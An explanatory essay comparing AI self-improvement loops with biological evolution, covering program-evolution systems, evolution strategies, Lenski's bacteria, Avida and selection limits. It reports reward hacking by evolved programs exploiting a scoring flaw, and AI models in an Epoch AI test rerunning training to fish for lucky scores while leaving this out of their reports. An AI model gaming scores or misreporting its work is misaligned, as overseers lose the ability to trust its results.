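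The best balance between the number of runs and the steps in each run also varied. With 800 candidates for the scheduling task, EvoX did best with four long runs of 196 steps, while another system did best with 36 short runs of 22 steps. Nobody has found a way to predict the best balance without trying many.

Extra candidates are more useful if they differ from one another. Georgiev and colleagues observed that AlphaEvolve sometimes did worse with only the strongest models than when it occasionally used cheaper ones too. The cheaper models' suggestions were worse on the whole, but they added variety. Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often improved the results even on the one measure they cared about, perhaps because this kept a wider variety of good programs in the prompts.

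A parallel search can also combine its discoveries. If 100 sandboxes yield ten independent changes that each make training 1% faster, applying all ten makes it 10.5% faster after one round. Keeping only the best change from each round would take ten rounds to reach the same speedup. Combining changes is the most promising way for parallel search to replace some sequential rounds, but it works only if the improvements are independent.

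Separate edits often can't be combined without losing some of their gains. Two edits may rewrite the same function in incompatible ways, or fix the same weakness, in which case the second adds nothing. That may be why ELITE's first merged agent scored no higher than the best single proposal it drew on.

Parallel machines can also shorten each cycle instead of testing more candidates per cycle. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to test one candidate, but new generations appear slowly unless many machines share the test. If the work divides evenly, 1,000 machines can finish it in six minutes. That may be a better use of them than having each machine spend 100 hours testing a different candidate.

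### What width costs

Candidates that run at the same time can't build on one another's results, so some repeat the same work. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on one problem with between two and 20 parallel threads. Runs with more threads beat the previous record much sooner but needed more model calls in total, even though the threads shared their best results.

A search can also repeat earlier work. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines of code added in a typical run were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Much of the later work was adjusting numbers, which ordinary tuning software could often do more efficiently. Given 24 tests on a program from the middle of a run, the tuning software matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 cases.

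Another danger is premature convergence, in which the descendants of an early leader take over the population before the search has explored the alternatives. This is worst when the leader scores well only by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In one task, programs had to schedule a batch of database transactions quickly, but the scoring program didn't check that they had scheduled all of them. The 69 best programs in one run all left out most of the transactions.

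Wide searches are particularly likely to find such tricks because they keep only the best of many results. One of the systems in *Evolution or Illusion?* scored 4,766 on this task in an average run and 21,277 in the best of 40. The top score came from a program that scheduled one transaction out of 100, a trick that only two of the 40 runs found.

Some problems don't need a population. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single script that makes one model call per step and always works on the best program so far. It has no database of programs and no islands, but it broke ten circle-packing records for $28.

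### Evolving the weights directly

AlphaEvolve and its relatives edit programs, but evolution can also work on a model's weights. An evolution strategy makes many copies of a model and adds different random noise to the weights of each. It scores the copies, then shifts the original towards the noise that did well:

new weights = old weights + step size × average of (score × noise)

Each score is relative to the average, so the weights move in the opposite direction to noise that scored below average. Like ordinary training, this method doesn't require anyone to know what any weight does.

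An evolution strategy suits large numbers of machines because they only need to exchange scores, since each machine can recreate the others' noise from an agreed random seed. In ordinary training, chips have to exchange an adjustment for every weight. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI took ten minutes to train a simulated humanoid to walk using 1,440 processor cores, compared with about 11 hours using 18 cores.

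In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues fine-tuned language models of up to eight billion weights with only 30 noisy copies per step, although many researchers had doubted that random noise could find useful directions among billions of weights. On a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the method beat standard reinforcement learning. Later that year, *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* introduced EGGROLL, which builds the noise from much smaller matrices and so runs very large populations about a hundred times faster. It was competitive with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

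In a January 2026 study, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues found that an evolution strategy nearly matched a common reinforcement learning method on mathematics and reasoning, using similar computing power. But the model lost much more of its earlier abilities than it did with reinforcement learning, apparently because the evolution strategy changed far more of the weights, and by larger amounts. SEAL, the system that writes its own study notes, had a similar problem.

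Ordinary gradient training also gets more information from each example. One pass through a text shows which way to adjust every weight, while a noisy copy of the model yields a single score. The difference matters less in reinforcement learning, where a long attempt may produce only one score anyway, which is probably why evolution strategies have done best there. A larger population makes each step more reliable, much as a larger batch does in gradient training, but the steps still have to happen in order.

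### What it would cost to rerun evolution

An AI with unlimited computing power wouldn't need clever edits, because it could simulate natural evolution, which produced human intelligence at least once. *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2012 paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, estimates how much computing power this would take. It assumes about 10^25 neurons alive at any time, most of them in insects, and a billion years of evolution simulated in one year. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second, so the simulation would need 10^37 operations per second for a year. Depending on how much detail the simulation needs, the estimate ranges from 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second.

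*Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world, estimates a total of about 10^41 operations over a billion years. It assumes that around 10^21 animals, mostly tiny worms, were alive at a time, and that each animal's nervous system performed the equivalent of 10,000 operations a second. Cotra used the total as one of several possible guides to how much computation it would take to build transformative AI, and gave it a weight of 10%. Shulman and Bostrom's range is equivalent to a total of between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations.

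Present computing power is far too little. As a rough assumption, suppose the world's AI chips are equivalent to 30 million Nvidia H100s, each performing about 10^15 operations a second. Running continuously at full speed, they would perform about 10^30 operations a year. They would need 100 billion years to reach Cotra's total, and 300 million years to reach even the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range.

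Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, and that spending on computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the world's chips would reach 10^41 operations a year in about 19 years. But spending would have to rise about 40-million-fold, which is impossible. If spending stayed flat and only hardware improved, it would take more than 60 years.

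These estimates could be too low because they cover only nervous systems, not the bodies and surroundings the animals would need. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved no matter how rarely that happens. If most planets like Earth never produce it, a single rerun would probably fail.

These estimates are surely far too high for a directed search, though. Natural selection favored whatever helped animals to reproduce, including resistance to parasites and the ability to digest leaves. An engineer could select for intelligence alone, and wouldn't have to wait for each animal to grow up. Better variation reduces the work even more. FunSearch, which used small models, typically needed millions of model-written candidates, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. Georgiev and colleagues note that searching with a language model often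 tests thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates than standard local search, which makes small changes to the solution itself. An AGI would also start with the general intelligence that evolution took a billion years to produce, so it would have no reason to repeat that process.

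## What biological evolution achieves in hundreds of thousands of generations

The popular claim's figure of hundreds of thousands of generations is close to the number separating people from the last ancestor they shared with chimpanzees. Estimating this number requires a date for the split and a generation length, which Allendorf and Ryman (2026) define in *Generation Length* as the average age of parents when their offspring are born. The generation length is about 27 years for people and 25 for chimpanzees. *Appropriate Assignment of Fossil Calibration Information* gives an estimate of 26.3 years for the common ancestor, though many studies assume 15 to 20.

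The date is also uncertain. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* compares full DNA sequences and dates the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. Allendorf and Ryman report an estimate of 7 to 8 million years, which agrees with the fossil record. At 26.3 years per generation, the full range of 5.5 to 8 million years gives 209,000 to 304,000 generations. *GC-biased gene conversion in X-chromosome palindromes* gets 350,000 by assuming seven million years and a round 20 years per generation.

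The same calculation also gives 350,000 generations for the chimpanzee line. Chimpanzees and humans descend from the same ancestor, but chimpanzee brains are still about a third the size of human brains. We therefore can't infer much from the number of generations unless we also know what selection favoured and how much it could change in each one.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The longest-running laboratory evolution experiment is still far short of hundreds of thousands of generations. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in separate flasks, with a little glucose as food. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into a fresh flask. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100).

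The Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE) had reached 82,000 generations when it returned to Michigan State University after three years in Texas, according to the university's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025). The LTEE's *Return of the coli* dates the restart to September 10, 2025. At 6.6 generations a day, the experiment will pass 100,000 generations in 2033 and 300,000 in about 2115. A generation takes 3.6 hours on average, slightly less than one iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

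Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples that they can later revive. To measure fitness, they mix an evolved population with a reference strain that forms colonies of a different colour, let both grow in the same flask, and divide one growth rate by the other. A fitness of 1.7 means that the evolved bacteria double 1.7 times for each doubling of the ancestor, not that they would grow 70% faster alone. *The stagnation paradox* reports that the evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each has a flask to itself.

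Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give a formula that fits the average over the first 50,000 generations:

fitness = (0.00515 × generations + 1)^0.095

| Generations | Fitness from the formula (ancestor = 1) |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.26 |
| 10,000 | 1.46 |
| 50,000 | 1.70 |
| 100,000 | 1.81 |
| 300,000 | 2.01 |

The last two rows extrapolate beyond the experiment. If the formula continues to hold, 300,000 generations will roughly double the bacteria's fitness, and half of that gain came in the first 14,000.

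A rival formula, which fitted the early data nearly as well, has a ceiling at 1.70. To test the two, Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the formula with a ceiling predicted a gain of 1.3% and the one without predicted 3.9%. The measured gain was 5.1%. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) reanalysed the data from the first 50,000 generations with two different measures of fitness. The formula without a ceiling fitted slightly better with both.

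So the bacteria keep improving, but more and more slowly. One reason is that a mutation tends to help a well-adapted cell less than a poorly adapted one. Another is that these bacteria reproduce without sex, so when two useful mutations arise in different cells, the two lineages compete. Usually one crowds out the other, and the losing lineage's mutation disappears.

Three of the nine populations also evolved mutation rates about 100 times as high as the ancestor's, and these became the three fittest. Their lead was modest, since a typical pair among the nine differs in fitness by only several percent. The hundredfold increase in mutation rate added little, just as extra sandboxes add little to a search that is already wide. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, and *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that several highly mutable populations later evolved lower rates.

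In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask did evolve a new ability. They began to eat citrate, a chemical in their food that helps them take up iron but that *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. Citrate was much more plentiful than glucose, so the population grew and the flask became visibly cloudier. None of the other 11 populations has evolved this ability since.

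Biologists disagree about why the ability to eat citrate took so long to evolve. One explanation is that the population first needed other mutations that happened to make the final step possible. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) still called the delay unexplained in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*. Minnich and Hovde (2025) propose a simpler explanation in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*. When they gave another strain of *E. coli* nothing but citrate to eat, citrate-eaters appeared within 12 to 100 generations. Lenski's strain has a broken gene that makes citrate harder to use, so it needed an extra mutation. Minnich and Hovde also argue that the daily transfers kept interrupting selection for the new ability. Lenski and others reply that these experiments don't show what happened in the original flask.

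Whoever is right, much the same ability took 31,000 generations to evolve in one experiment and at most 100 in another. Differences in the starting strain and the selection signal changed the number of generations needed by a factor of at least 300.

### Evolution at computer speed

Evolution can happen in software, without the delay of cell division. In the software world Avida, small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to examine how a complicated ability can evolve from nothing.

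Each population started with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Fifteen instructions copied the program and the rest did nothing. About one copy in five contained a random error. Every new program replaced another, so the population stayed the same size. Programs competed for processor time and got more of it for performing any of nine logic functions on 32-digit binary numbers. The two easiest functions each doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their digits match. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

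After about 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU. Lenski and colleagues then ran another 50 in which only EQU earned a reward. None of them evolved it, although they tried more different programs on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). The scoring rule mattered far more in this experiment than the number of programs tried, because without rewards for simpler functions, selection did not favor programs that contained the parts needed to build EQU.

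The researchers traced one successful line in detail. It took 111 genetic changes to reach EQU, of which 45 helped, 48 made no difference and 18 did harm. The change just before EQU cut the program's fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed that change, EQU disappeared. A rule that kept only improvements would have blocked this route. The same rule would have discarded two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent.

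By the end of the run, the line had accumulated 344 changes, 107 of them beneficial. That is about one effective generation for every 150 rounds of copying.

A run like this executes about 11 billion of the programs' instructions. A present-day computer could probably do that in under an hour and reach 300,000 generations within a day. As with AutoML-Zero, though, that speed depends on the programs and their tests being tiny, and these programs evolved a way to compare two numbers.

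### How much selection can add per generation

Biologists have also tried to calculate the most that one generation of selection can achieve. They measure this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. DNA has four letters, so it takes two bits to specify one position. Selection adds information when it makes some sequences more common than they would be by chance.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura set a limit of this kind in 1961, and Robert Worden derived a similar one in 1995. In both, the information gained per generation can't exceed the cost of selection, which depends on how unequally individuals reproduce. In the simplest case, selection removes part of each generation and the survivors all reproduce equally:

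maximum gain in bits = log₂(1 ÷ share that survives)

If half of each generation survives, selection can fix at most one bit per generation. Over 300,000 generations, that is at most 300,000 bits, or about 37 kilobytes, roughly the size of 6,000 words of plain text. The human genome has about three billion positions and could in principle hold 20,000 times as much.

Harsher selection raises the limit slowly. The limit is 6.6 bits if only one in 100 survives, and 17 bits if a single winner is picked from 100,000 candidates. This also shows why very wide searches gain so little per cycle.

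Sex raises the limit much more. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* recounts a model by David MacKay in which an asexual population gains about one bit of information per generation, while a sexual one can gain a number of bits proportional to the square root of its genome's size. Useful mutations from different parents can come together in one child, so selection can work on many positions at once.

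Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit:

gain per generation ≤ k × N × C

*N* is the size of the population, and *C* is the cost of selection in bits. The value of *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction if selection acts on both parents. This limit is at least *N* times Kimura's, because the older results assumed that selection overrides chance.

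In a population of 100, a new mutation with no effect has a one-in-100 chance of eventually spreading to everyone. Selection could make this certain by letting only the one carrier reproduce, which would add 6.6 bits of information but require 6.6 bits of selection. If selection only slightly improved the mutation's odds, it would add much less information, but up to 100 times as much per bit of selection. A population can apply such weak selection to a great many genes at once.

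For humans, Hledík and colleagues consider a hypothetical population of 10,000 with a selection cost of 0.03. The limit is then 600 bits per generation, or about 22 megabytes over 300,000 generations. They doubt that human evolution came near this rate, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed some gains. Selection also has to keep removing harmful mutations to preserve the information already accumulated.

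The same accounting applies to a self-improvement loop. If a loop tries one change at a time and learns only whether it passed, each test supplies at most one bit. When one change in 35 passes, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, the average is about 0.19 bits, because most tests fail, as expected. A hundred thousand such tests would supply a little over two kilobytes. Any other information in the improved system has to come from the proposed changes, and an AI, unlike random mutation, can use a lot of knowledge to choose them.

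### Returns to better brains

Even 22 megabytes is a small amount of information to account for the difference between an ape and a person, so intelligence may be fairly easy to improve once the basic machinery exists. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument from the fossil record.

He is answering the view that each further gain in intelligence takes exponentially more work, so that a self-improving AI would soon stall. If brains were like that, evolution might have needed ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from the earlier, more apelike *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took roughly two million years, or something like 80,000 generations, and the step to *Homo sapiens* took a little over one and a half million years, or something like 60,000 generations. Brain size about doubled in the first step and grew by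 about half in the second, so the absolute increase was similar.

Yudkowsky adds that people have never been able to use their discoveries to redesign their own brains. They developed farming, science and computers with much the same brains. An AI could use its gains to get faster processors and better algorithms, so he expects its progress to be much steeper than human progress.

He calls the comparison of intervals "incredibly oversimplified" and offers a longer analysis that reaches roughly the same conclusion. The comparison uses time to measure evolution's search effort. But in Hledík and colleagues' formula, the most that selection can achieve in a generation depends on population size and on how much reproductive success varies. If selection for intelligence was ten times as strong in the later period, improvements could have become ten times harder to find without taking any longer.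 Stronger selection is plausible because a clever individual probably had more to gain once its group lived by tools and cooperation.

Fitness gains in Lenski's bacteria slow over time, a pattern that Yudkowsky says is missing from human evolution. By the fitted formula, the bacteria took about 14,000 generations to go from a fitness of 1.0 to 1.5, and would need another 270,000 or so, about 20 times as many, to reach 2.0. But conditions in the flasks stay almost constant, while human ancestors kept changing their surroundings and one another. Those changes may have created new ways to benefit from a better brain.

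A common reply to Yudkowsky is that culture accounts for much of what humans can do. People began farming about 12,000 years ago, fewer than 500 generations back, and their brains have changed little since. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well, because the explorers lacked skills that the locals had built up over many generations. In a 2007 study, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at reasoning about space, quantities and causes, but much better at learning from others.

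If accumulated knowledge explains most of what people can do, the returns to better brains could have fallen steeply while human abilities kept growing. Yudkowsky's supporters can answer that some change in the brain made culture possible, with an enormous return. But a species may gain the ability to accumulate culture only once, and an AI trained on human writing already has much of the benefit.

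Another reply is that evolution may have mostly enlarged an existing design, which would take few genetic changes and fit a small information budget. Suzana Herculano-Houzel's *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) reports that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly what one would expect in a primate brain of its size. That is around three times as many as a chimpanzee has. These counts support the idea that more of the same machinery can produce much greater intelligence, but they are weaker evidence that a long series of redesigns would do so. The closest equivalent in AI is training a larger model, which takes more chips and a long training run, but not 100,000 rounds of editing.

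Finally, natural selection acted on other traits besides intelligence. A large brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest and makes birth more dangerous. Brains may have grown slowly because food was scarce, even if better designs were easy to find. This weakens Yudkowsky's comparison, because nobody knows how much of the selection in either interval was for intelligence.

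## How self-editing differs from natural selection

Natural selection relies on random mutations, and each new animal starts life knowing almost nothing. An AI that edits itself can choose its changes and pass on what it has learned, so it could get much further than evolution in the same number of generations. How much further depends largely on how good its choices are.

| Feature | Natural selection | Self-editing AI |
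|---|---|---|
| Source of changes | Random mutation | Proposals based on knowledge and earlier results |
| What offspring inherit | Genes, but almost nothing the parent learned | Code, weights and notes, including stored lessons |
| Copying | A new body that has to grow up and learn | A finished system, ready to work |
| Recombination | Random, mostly within a species | Deliberate, from any compatible source |
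| Size of steps | Usually small, because every intermediate has to survive | Any size, because a broken version costs only testing |
| Basis for selection | Reproduction | A test score |

### Copying, recombining and redesigning

A chimpanzee that works out a better way to crack nuts can't pass the skill on through its genes, so its young have to learn by watching. A trained model's knowledge is in its weights, so a copy has all of it from the start. Some models also learn from practice after training. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. If a model keeps such lessons in a file, copying the file passes them on. Getting them into the weights takes more training and risks the kind of forgetting seen in SEAL.

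Copying also spreads a good change faster. In a population of *N* individuals, a mutation that gives its carriers a reproductive advantage of *s* reaches everyone after roughly this long:

generations ≈ 2 × ln(N) ÷ s

A mutation that gives a 1% reproductive advantage takes about 1,800 generations to spread through a population of 10,000, or some 50,000 years for people. A company can switch every copy of a model to a better version within days. But many mutations can spread at the same time, so the delay slows evolution as a whole less than the time for a single mutation suggests.

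Sexual reproduction shuffles genes blindly and works only between closely related organisms. An AI can choose what to combine, such as a memory system from one agent, a search procedure from another, and an idea from a research paper. Weights are harder to combine. Averaging the weights of two models can work if both started from the same trained model, but it usually produces a model that works badly if the two were trained separately.

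In 1930 the biologist Ronald Fisher explained why mutations with large effects rarely help. A tiny random change is about as likely to move an organism towards a better form as away from it, but a large one usually overshoots or disturbs something else. Evolution therefore tends to modify existing designs, even poor ones. In a giraffe, a nerve to the voice box runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of several metres. An engineer could reroute it. An AI can likewise replace a whole part of its harness, leaving the system broken in a sandbox until the new part works. It can also redesign the network, but then it has to train a new model.

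Natural selection has an advantage over a test score because it can't suffer from reward hacking. Its only criterion is reproduction, so any organism that reproduces has met it. However, an AI's developers can select for intelligence directly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that human abilities seem to have taken off suddenly because evolution had mostly been selecting for other things until the selection pressures changed. He expects AI to improve more smoothly because developers select for usefulness all along.

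### How good the proposals are

If an AI uses foresight when it proposes changes, they should help much more often than random mutations do. The table compares the two, using bacteria and some of the experiments described earlier.

| Source of changes | Share that helped, or that the system kept |
|---|---|
| Random mutations in *E. coli*, 2001 estimate | roughly 1 in a million |
| Random mutations in *E. coli*, 2007 estimate | about 1 in 150 |
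| Karpathy's autoresearch | 1 in 35 |
| AIDE² | 1 in 14 |
| Small models rewriting their instructions, after the first rewrite | between 1 in 25 and 2 in 5 |
| ELITE's first seven proposals in one run | 6 in 7 |

The estimates for bacteria come from experiments by Marianne Imhof and Christian Schlötterer in 2001 and by Lília Perfeito and colleagues in 2007. Perfeito's team included smaller populations, in which fewer useful mutations crowd one another out before anyone can detect them. If the team's figure is right, the autoresearch agent's changes succeeded only about four times as often as random mutations in a bacterium. The average benefit was similar, at about 1% for the mutations and 0.6% for the agent's kept changes.

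This comparison is unfair to the AI in some ways. Genomes tolerate small random changes fairly well, while a random change to a program usually stops it from running. Blind search through programs therefore needs far more attempts than a language model does. But the comparison also favors the AI, because some of the changes a self-editing loop keeps only appeared to help by chance.

ELITE started from an agent that was easy to improve, and AI success rates were much lower where the easy improvements were gone. We would expect this if the models mostly apply known fixes. Knowing these fixes is a form of foresight, but the models may run out of them long before 100,000 generations.

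Experiments on training small models support the same conclusion. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It gave them no internet access, partly because agents in earlier experiments may have focused too much on other people's entries. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful techniques all resembled ones in the research literature. But Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models at choosing experiments, carrying them out and interpreting noisy results.

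In the CIFAR-10 contest, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved an older program mostly by shortening its training, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026). Every run cut the schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Human researchers have sometimes taken much larger steps. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of Muon, a new way of calculating the adjustments to a network's weights. In October 2024, Muon cut the training time in the NanoGPT contest by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. On a similar task, the autoresearch agent's 20 improvements together saved 11%.

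Genewein and colleagues suggest that this gap may exist because AI systems learn mostly from concepts people have already formed, and may be unable to form new ones from raw data. They count this among several obstacles that might slow progress.

### Tests of original research

In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which people had recently invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper. Each model got a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours on graphics chips, but no internet access.

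Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower, and correcting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from methods it already had access to.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. A self-improvement loop that relied on these reports would have counted both chance gains as improvements.

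Newer models had probably read the SDPO paper during training, so the task was closer to remembering a method than inventing one. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 did not succeed even when given the text of the paper. So the models had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

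In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research with no score to raise. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. One question was about controlling a chatbot's personality, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was designed for. The original researchers graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

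The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Their first hypotheses were similar to the experts', but they dropped them after small tests on handmade or artificial data. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other concluded from a few failed signals that no such signal would work, which one reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy.

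The agents could also review their own drafts. In fifteen rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use.

Mistaken foresight can hold a search back, because an agent stops exploring ideas it thinks won't work. Random mutation doesn't rule anything out in advance. Both the Darwin Gödel Machine and the programs in Avida reached their best results through versions that seemed worse than the ones before them.

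Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. A better harness might also have helped, but nearly all the same failures appeared when the team repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness.

Other tests have had similar results. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell below the target on a set of 25 machine-learning research problems that required them to design their own experiments and measures of success. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated models for METR, an organisation that tests AI. One task was to design new AI tests, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains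 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These failures matter less if AI progress consists mostly of routine improvements. Genewein and colleagues say that the computing power needed for a given result has been falling about threefold a year, largely because of many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that Claude can handle the incremental work between major shifts in method, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic have recently been advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thinks AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the speedup (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

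Two members of Kirgis's team are more cautious. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect quick progress on tasks where a computer can check success, such as making an existing system more efficient, but they doubt that this will lead to broad self-improvement. Who is right depends on how much of AI development needs open-ended research, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know.

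### Three routes to improvement

People owe their present abilities to culture and cooperation as well as genes. Genewein and colleagues similarly divide recursive self-improvement into genetic, memetic and cooperative forms.

Genetic self-improvement changes the AI's design, including its code, training methods and chips. Genetic improvement has been slow in people, but AIs can change their own designs quickly and precisely, so Genewein and colleagues think it could matter much more for AIs. The pace depends on what is being changed, from minutes for a harness edit to months for a new frontier model.

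Memetic self-improvement is the equivalent of culture. It works through anything an AI produces that saves later effort, such as a proof, a software tool or a set of notes. Other AIs can use a new tool as soon as they can find it, without retraining. A later training run can also build the results into the weights, which is how AlphaZero became superhuman with a fixed design. This can be very fast, but it depends on selecting good material. When researchers repeatedly trained models on their own unfiltered output, performance levelled off or got worse.

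Cooperative self-improvement comes from dividing up the work. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein couldn't have developed general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food. Specialists do more with the same resources, and the group can use what it saves to grow and specialise further. These gains don't require new models. However, a larger group spends more of its time coordinating. Most of today's AI teams consist of general models with different instructions, so they often gain from working in parallel rather than from specialising. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether this route will become important.

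The popular claim concerns only the genetic route. An AI could improve greatly through the other two routes even if its design went through very few generations, much as people went from farming to spaceflight with nearly the same brains.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on feedback

Yudkowsky argues that an AI could improve very fast because of a feedback loop that he thinks was missing from earlier history. People could never use their discoveries to redesign their own brains, but an AI that understood its own reasoning could use each discovery to reason better and so find the next one. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that past growth is therefore a poor guide to how fast an AI would improve. He expected the AI's improvement either to stall or to accelerate sharply, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at just the right rate.

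Hanson answered that almost anything can look unprecedented or familiar, depending on how one describes it. Earlier kinds of growth had also opened up new ways to grow, so the question was how much this case differed from them. Readers who joined the debate gave earlier examples of such feedback. Brains have influenced later brains through mate choice, and computers have helped design their successors for decades. People also use writing and machines to think, so in a sense they have been improving their own minds all along.

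The choice of mates is a weak example, because it can only select among people who already exist, often for reasons other than intelligence. Computers are a better example, but their history doesn't clearly support an intelligence explosion, because chipmakers have had to spend more and more on research to keep up the pace of improvement. Yudkowsky challenged his critics to name something other than diminishing returns that could plausibly slow an AI's self-improvement and that the AI couldn't remove. Experiments since then suggest slow tests and unreliable scores as two candidates, although a much more capable AI might find ways around both.

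In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, become better at producing later ones. But there is little evidence so far that this improvement reliably accelerates.

### Learning within a lifetime

Some critics think evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares the genome to the program code of a learning algorithm, and a person's lifetime of learning to a training run. Because people write learning algorithms deliberately, Byrnes doesn't expect them to repeat evolution's blind search for one in order to build an AGI.

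Quintin Pope uses a similar distinction in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) to explain why human abilities rose so quickly. People had always learned during their lives, but most of what they learned was lost when they died. Once culture could pass on much more of it, abilities grew far faster than genes could change. AI developers already keep what a training run produces, so Pope sees no similar loss for an AI to eliminate and no reason to expect the same sudden jump.

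A long training run can adjust a model's weights hundreds of thousands of times, with each adjustment building on the last. If training resembles a lifetime of learning, these adjustments are more like moments of learning than generations. An AI that rewrote the learning algorithm itself would be doing something closer to what evolution does, but it would design the changes deliberately, with whatever foresight it had.

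### When evolution would take over

So far, the comparison has assumed that one AI, or its developers, decides which versions to keep. If many versions instead copy themselves and compete for computing power, the ones that make the most copies become the most common, whether or not they are more intelligent. Suppose two versions start in equal numbers. One does better research, and the other's numbers grow by 10% a day relative to the first. After 100 days, the better copier outnumbers the better researcher by almost 14,000 to one.

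Spiegelman's test-tube experiments show how far this can go. His team started with the RNA of a virus and repeatedly moved samples into fresh solution. After 74 transfers, the RNA had lost 83% of its length. It no longer needed the genes for infecting bacteria, and shorter molecules were quicker to copy.

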